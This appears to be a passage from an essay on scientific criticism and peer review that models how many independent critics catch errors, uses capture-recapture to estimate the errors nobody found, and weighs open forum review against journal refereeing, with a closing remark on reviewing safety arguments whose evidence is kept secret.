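With p = 0.05, the chance that at least one critic finds the error is 14% for three critics and over 99% for 101. So the best reason to invite many critics, unlike Condorcet's, holds even when most of them are wrong.

When one critic finds an error, the others still have to recognise it. Economists could check Pasinetti's counterexample to Levhari's theorem by arithmetic, but Grete Hermann's objection to von Neumann's proof had little effect on physicists for three decades. If the critic disputes a contested premise, there may be nothing for the others to recognise. More critics also raise more false alarms. If each has a 10% chance of raising one, 101 critics will raise about ten, and somebody has to sort through them.

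The formula fails when critics share a blind spot. Suppose they all trained in the same field, and there is a 50% chance that the flaw is of a kind that their training makes invisible. Otherwise, each has a 10% chance of noticing it. Any one critic's overall chance is still 5%, but a large group does much worse than the formula predicts:

| Number of critics | Independent critics | Critics with a shared blind spot |
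|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 3 | 14% | 14% |
| 10 | 40% | 33% |
| 101 | 99% | 50% |

The columns barely differ for three critics, so a trial with a small panel can't show how much a larger one would help. After 101 critics from this field, another one adds almost nothing to the chance of catching a flaw, while an outsider with a 10% chance of noticing the kind of flaw invisible to them would add five percentage points.

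Software companies have long used small teams to look for defects in code and design documents. El-Emam and Laitenberger (1999), in *Evaluating Capture-recapture Models with Two Inspectors*, cite a literature review in which inspections found 57% of defects on average. They also describe a controlled experiment in which teams of four found few more defects than teams of two, though both did better than one inspector. If two independent inspectors find 57% of defects, four should find about 82%. The inspectors in the teams of four may have noticed the same easy defects, or tried less hard because they knew that three others were looking.

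### Estimating the errors that nobody found

The overlap between critics' reports can help us estimate how many errors they missed. Biologists use the same idea to estimate the size of animal populations. They catch some animals, mark them, release them, and see how many in the next catch have marks.

Suppose one critic finds six errors and another finds five, including three of the first critic's six. The second critic seems to find about half of the errors there are. Since she found five, there should be about ten:

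$$\hat N=\frac{6\times5}{3}=10$$

Together they have found eight different errors, so about two remain.

This calculation assumes that both critics read the same version, that they work separately, and that all errors are equally hard to find. It also assumes that every report is correct and that someone recognises when two reports describe the same error. If the critics confer, they will agree more often and the estimate will be too low. False alarms usually raise it. If one of the reports made only by the first critic is a false alarm, the correct calculation is 5 × 5 / 3, or about 8.3.

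Differences in difficulty matter most for safety arguments. Imagine ten easy errors, which each critic has a 60% chance of finding, and ten hard ones, which each has a 10% chance of finding. On average each critic finds seven errors, and 3.7 of them are the same. The estimate is then about

$$\frac{7\times7}{3.7}\approx13.2$$

Together the critics have found 10.3 different errors, so they would conclude that about three remain when almost ten actually do. The errors both critics found are nearly all easy ones, which makes both look more thorough than they are. An error that neither could ever see, such as a premise they both take for granted, doesn't affect the estimate.

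*A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content* (Briand, El-Emam and colleagues, 2001) compared several capture-recapture estimates with the actual number of defects in software requirements documents. The estimates tended to be too low, and with fewer than four inspectors none was accurate enough. The paper recommends a method that allows for some defects being harder to find than others. *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections* (Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam) also found that the estimates were too low, and improved them with a correction based on experience.

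For teams of two, El-Emam and Laitenberger's simulations favoured a formula by the statistician Douglas Chapman, which adds one to each count and subtracts one at the end. In the first example it gives

$$\frac{7\times6}{4}-1=9.5$$

If the two critics had found no errors in common, the simpler formula would require dividing by zero, while Chapman's would give an estimate of 41 errors in total. Neither critic should take that estimate literally, but it is a good reason to ask for another review.

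For a safety argument, it seems best to treat the estimate as a rough minimum. It can give reason to keep looking for errors, but it is only weak reassurance when it is zero. The method also requires critics to write their reports separately, which they rarely do in comment threads. People seldom repeat an objection that somebody has already made, so a thread doesn't show how many critics noticed the error.

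### Will enough critics turn up?

Arvan and colleagues admit that their evidence on participation is anecdotal. They cite the criticism of Lisi's theory of everything and of Shinichi Mochizuki's claimed proof of the abc conjecture, a famous problem about whole numbers. In 2012 Mochizuki posted about 500 pages on his website, and mathematicians debated possible flaws on blogs and in preprints. Both men claimed spectacular results, so these cases are weak evidence of how many people would review an ordinary paper.

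Their better argument is that journals waste reviews. If a paper goes to three journals in turn and each asks two referees, six people write reports, but the last editor usually sees only two. An open site would keep all six without extra work. Earlier reports are less useful if the authors revise the paper between reviews, but a report on a central flaw may still apply.

This argument concerns the average number of reviews, but attention is uneven. Suppose 100 papers get 300 reviews, and each reviewer is right 60% of the time. If every paper gets three reviews, the majority is right about 65% of the time. If two famous papers get 101 reviews each and the other 98 get one each, the average is still three, but the verdicts are right only about 61% of the time. The verdicts on the two famous papers become very reliable, while those on the other 98 become less reliable.

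In an essay on public debate, Bright and Heesen also describe how people who already have an audience find it easier to get a larger one. Heesen and Bright (2021), in *Is Peer Review a Good Idea?*, concede that this could get worse without journals, since publication in a prestigious journal can bring an unknown researcher readers. They reply that the problem would partly correct itself, because ambitious researchers could benefit from good ideas that everyone else had ignored. But that gives researchers much more incentive to look for useful work than to look for mistakes in obscure work.

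Critics also earn little academic credit. The Scholarly Kitchen's *The Problems With Calling Comments Post-Publication Peer Review* (2012) points out that publishing a better study earns more. But when an argument is untestable, there may be no better study to do, so the criticism itself has to earn the credit. Arvan and colleagues suggest signed reviews, so that other academics can see who contributes, and public recognition for the best reviewers. Academics already referee for journals unpaid because they feel that they should, and perhaps they would feel the same duty to an open site.

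### Do open critics judge independently?

Referees normally write their reports without seeing each other's, but open reviewers can read everything posted before theirs. Imagine that each reviewer's own view is right with probability p, but with probability r the reviewer copies a famous person who posted early. If the famous person is wrong, each of the others ends up right with probability (1 − r)p. A large crowd will then overrule the mistake only if this exceeds one half, which means

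$$r<1-\frac{1}{2p}$$

For p = 0.6, the limit is one in six. If more reviewers than that copy the famous reviewer, even a huge crowd's verdict is only as good as that reviewer's.

Arvan and colleagues reply that a crowd can tolerate a lot of deference if reviewers add some insight of their own. This is true of highly competent reviewers, since the limit is 44% for p = 0.9. They also point out that academics enjoy disagreeing, and that markets on replications, where traders see each other's opinions through the price, predicted at least as well as surveys. But unlike people who upvote a bad review, traders lost money when they copied a mistake.

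Limiting contact between researchers may sometimes help them reach the right answer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Social Dimensions of Scientific Knowledge* describes a model by Kevin Zollman in which a community can settle permanently on the wrong theory if all its members share results with each other. If each member talks to only two neighbours, the community is more likely to get the right answer but takes longer. Other researchers found that the effect disappears with more members or a bigger difference between the theories, so it is a reason for caution rather than a general rule.

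Reviewers who never communicate can still make the same mistake. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2016) argue in *Jury Theorems* that independence and competence are in fundamental tension. For example, if an argument is wrong but looks convincing to anyone with the usual training, most reviewers will accept it even if they judge it separately. Adding more reviewers then makes a wrong majority verdict more likely.

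Muller (2025), in *Crowd-sourced peer review*, gives a similar counterexample. If established researchers favour work that agrees with their own, the chance that a revolutionary paper gets published falls towards zero as the number of reviewers grows. For example, if each reviewer has a 40% chance of approving such a paper, a majority of three approves it 35% of the time, and a majority of 101 only about 2% of the time. A writer on the academic blog Duck of Minerva argues that a good editor doesn't just count reviewers' votes, and can protect a radical challenge that most of them dislike.

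Arvan and colleagues think journals are more prone to this problem, because editors choose established specialists who know each other and have their own views to defend. They may be right, but replacing the specialists with a larger group of voters wouldn't solve it if the public shared the specialists' assumptions. Muller's counterexample weakens the case for voting much more than the case for open criticism, because even if ninety-eight people outvote three critics who have found a flaw, readers can still see what the three wrote.

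### Experts and everybody else

A crowd can also be worse than the expert it replaces. Suppose an expert is right 90% of the time, and two other readers are right 60% of the time. If all three vote, the majority is right with probability

$$0.9\times(1-0.4^2)+0.1\times0.6^2=0.792$$

so adding two readers who are better than chance has cut the accuracy from 90% to 79%.

The remedy is to give each reviewer a weight of ln(p/(1 − p)), which is 2.2 for the expert and 0.4 for each of the others. The expert then outvotes the other two, but would lose to six such reviewers who all agreed. Setting these weights requires knowing how good each reviewer is. Abramowitz, Lev and Mattei (2025) study panels whose chairs set the weights and may misjudge the reviewers. In many of their simulations, adding reviewers worked better than adding chairs. They also warn that Condorcet's result about very large crowds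 has little practical relevance to panels this small.

Arvan and colleagues accept that their argument fails if journals choose much better reviewers and nobody knows the right weights. They doubt that journals choose such reviewers. Referees of the same paper often disagree, and in one study they disagreed almost as much as if they had decided at random. In a 1982 study, researchers resubmitted twelve articles to the psychology journals that had already published them, with invented authors at less prestigious institutions. Nine articles reached review, and the journals rejected eight of them, often for "serious methodological flaws".

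These results are embarrassing for journals, but they mostly concern whether a paper deserves publication, which depends on novelty and importance as well as correctness. Two referees can disagree about publication and still both be able to spot a wrong step in a proof. Few members of the public could have written Robertson's report on Einstein and Rosen. But adding a weak critic can't reduce the chance that somebody in the group finds an error, except by distracting the others with false alarms. Since a majority can outvote an expert, the obvious compromise is to let everyone object and leave the verdict to people who can check the objections. Arvan and colleagues propose a partial version of this, in which the site shows experts' average score separately from everyone's.

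### Fear of reprisal

People who find a mistake in a powerful person's work may keep quiet for fear of retaliation. The psychologist Adam Mastroianni reports in *The dance of the naked emperors* (Experimental History) that a professor hinted at trying to get him fired after he called for an end to peer review. Hiding referees' names reduces that fear and, according to *Social Biases and Solutions for Procedural Objectivity* (Lee and Schunn, 2011), stops referees from using a review to win the author's favour. Reviewers whom a funder pays and publicly names lack that anonymity, and they may want to work for the same funder again.

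Open sites can allow pseudonyms, as LessWrong did for titotal. Arvan and colleagues say that if anonymity matters, an open system could offer it too, perhaps for a limited period before the site reveals the names. Anonymity would protect critics, but it conflicts with two of the other remedies, because anonymous critics earn no credit and readers can't easily judge their expertise. It works best for errors that readers can check for themselves. In a small field, authors may still recognise a critic from the objection.

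### Longino's four conditions

The philosopher Helen Longino approaches the problem without counting critics. In her view, data never support a theory on their own, because scientists need background assumptions to decide what the data are evidence for. The main protection against bad assumptions is criticism from people who don't share them. Longino, in *Cognitive and Non-Cognitive Values in Science*, sets out four conditions that a community must meet for such criticism to be effective:

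1. It has publicly recognised places for criticising evidence, methods, assumptions and reasoning.
2. Its beliefs change over time in response to criticism. Merely tolerating dissent is not enough.
3. It has public standards that critics can appeal to, and these are themselves open to criticism.
4. It includes all relevant points of view, and nobody wins agreement through political or economic power.

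Longino later called the fourth condition *tempered* equality. It does not make everyone an equal authority on every subject, and people can lose their standing if they fail to respond to criticism. The third condition lets a community ignore complaints that have no bearing on its goals.

Confidential refereeing does badly on the first condition, since readers never see the reports, and well on the second, since an editor can refuse to publish until the authors respond. Forums tend to do well on the first and badly on the second. The argument over functional decision theory stalled on the third condition because the two sides had no agreed standard for comparing decision theories.

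Longino's conditions also suggest why a hundred critics may be no better than three. Lee and Schunn observe that background beliefs are harder to notice when the whole community shares them. In their survey of editors of general philosophy journals, which received 17 replies, half of the editors said they considered choosing referees who disagreed with the author, and about 63% sometimes decided on the basis of a single report. An editor who picks one opponent may get more useful criticism than a forum with a hundred sympathetic members. But the editor has to know who the opponents are, while an open site can attract critics nobody thought to ask.

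### Should open review replace journals?

Heesen and Bright would abolish review before publication. Authors would post papers when they thought them ready, and journals would later choose the best of those already public. Results would reach other researchers sooner, and referees would spend less time on papers that don't interest them. They argue that there is little evidence for the supposed benefits of the present system, such as catching fraud. They also say that the evidence on some questions is too thin to settle the matter.

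*Peer review may not be such a bad idea* (2022) replies that they overlook the cost of changing systems, how review before publication can prevent bias, and the problems that publishing more papers would cause. Some defenders of journals add that outsiders can't check specialist work, so they need a qualified person to have read it, with enough privacy to be frank and enough power to demand changes. A forum comment doesn't reliably meet any of these requirements. Defenders also point to evidence that papers referees recommend more strongly are later cited more, but people cite false results too, as they did Levhari's theorem.

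Heesen and Bright acknowledge that outsiders would lose a guarantee, though they doubt it is worth much. They suggest that inclusion in a journal could still signal approval, and that this approval would be better informed because it would come months or years after publication. That might suit science as a whole, but a government that has to decide next month would have only comments to go on, without a verdict.

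Copeland and Marin (2024) recommend forum-based review for philosophy as the best way to promote transparency and democracy, which are good aims but different from finding the most errors. Some journals and platforms already combine open criticism with refereeing. Upstream's *Response to reviewers* describes an author's experience with MetaROR, which reviews work that is already public. Each reviewer reported separately, and readers can see the reviews and the platform's overall assessment. An arrangement like this preserves the overlap between reports and lets outsiders add what the reviewers missed.

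Open criticism doesn't help with a safety argument that its owner can't or won't publish. When the evidence is secret, a few reviewers with access to it, as METR had at Anthropic, may find errors that no number of outsiders could.
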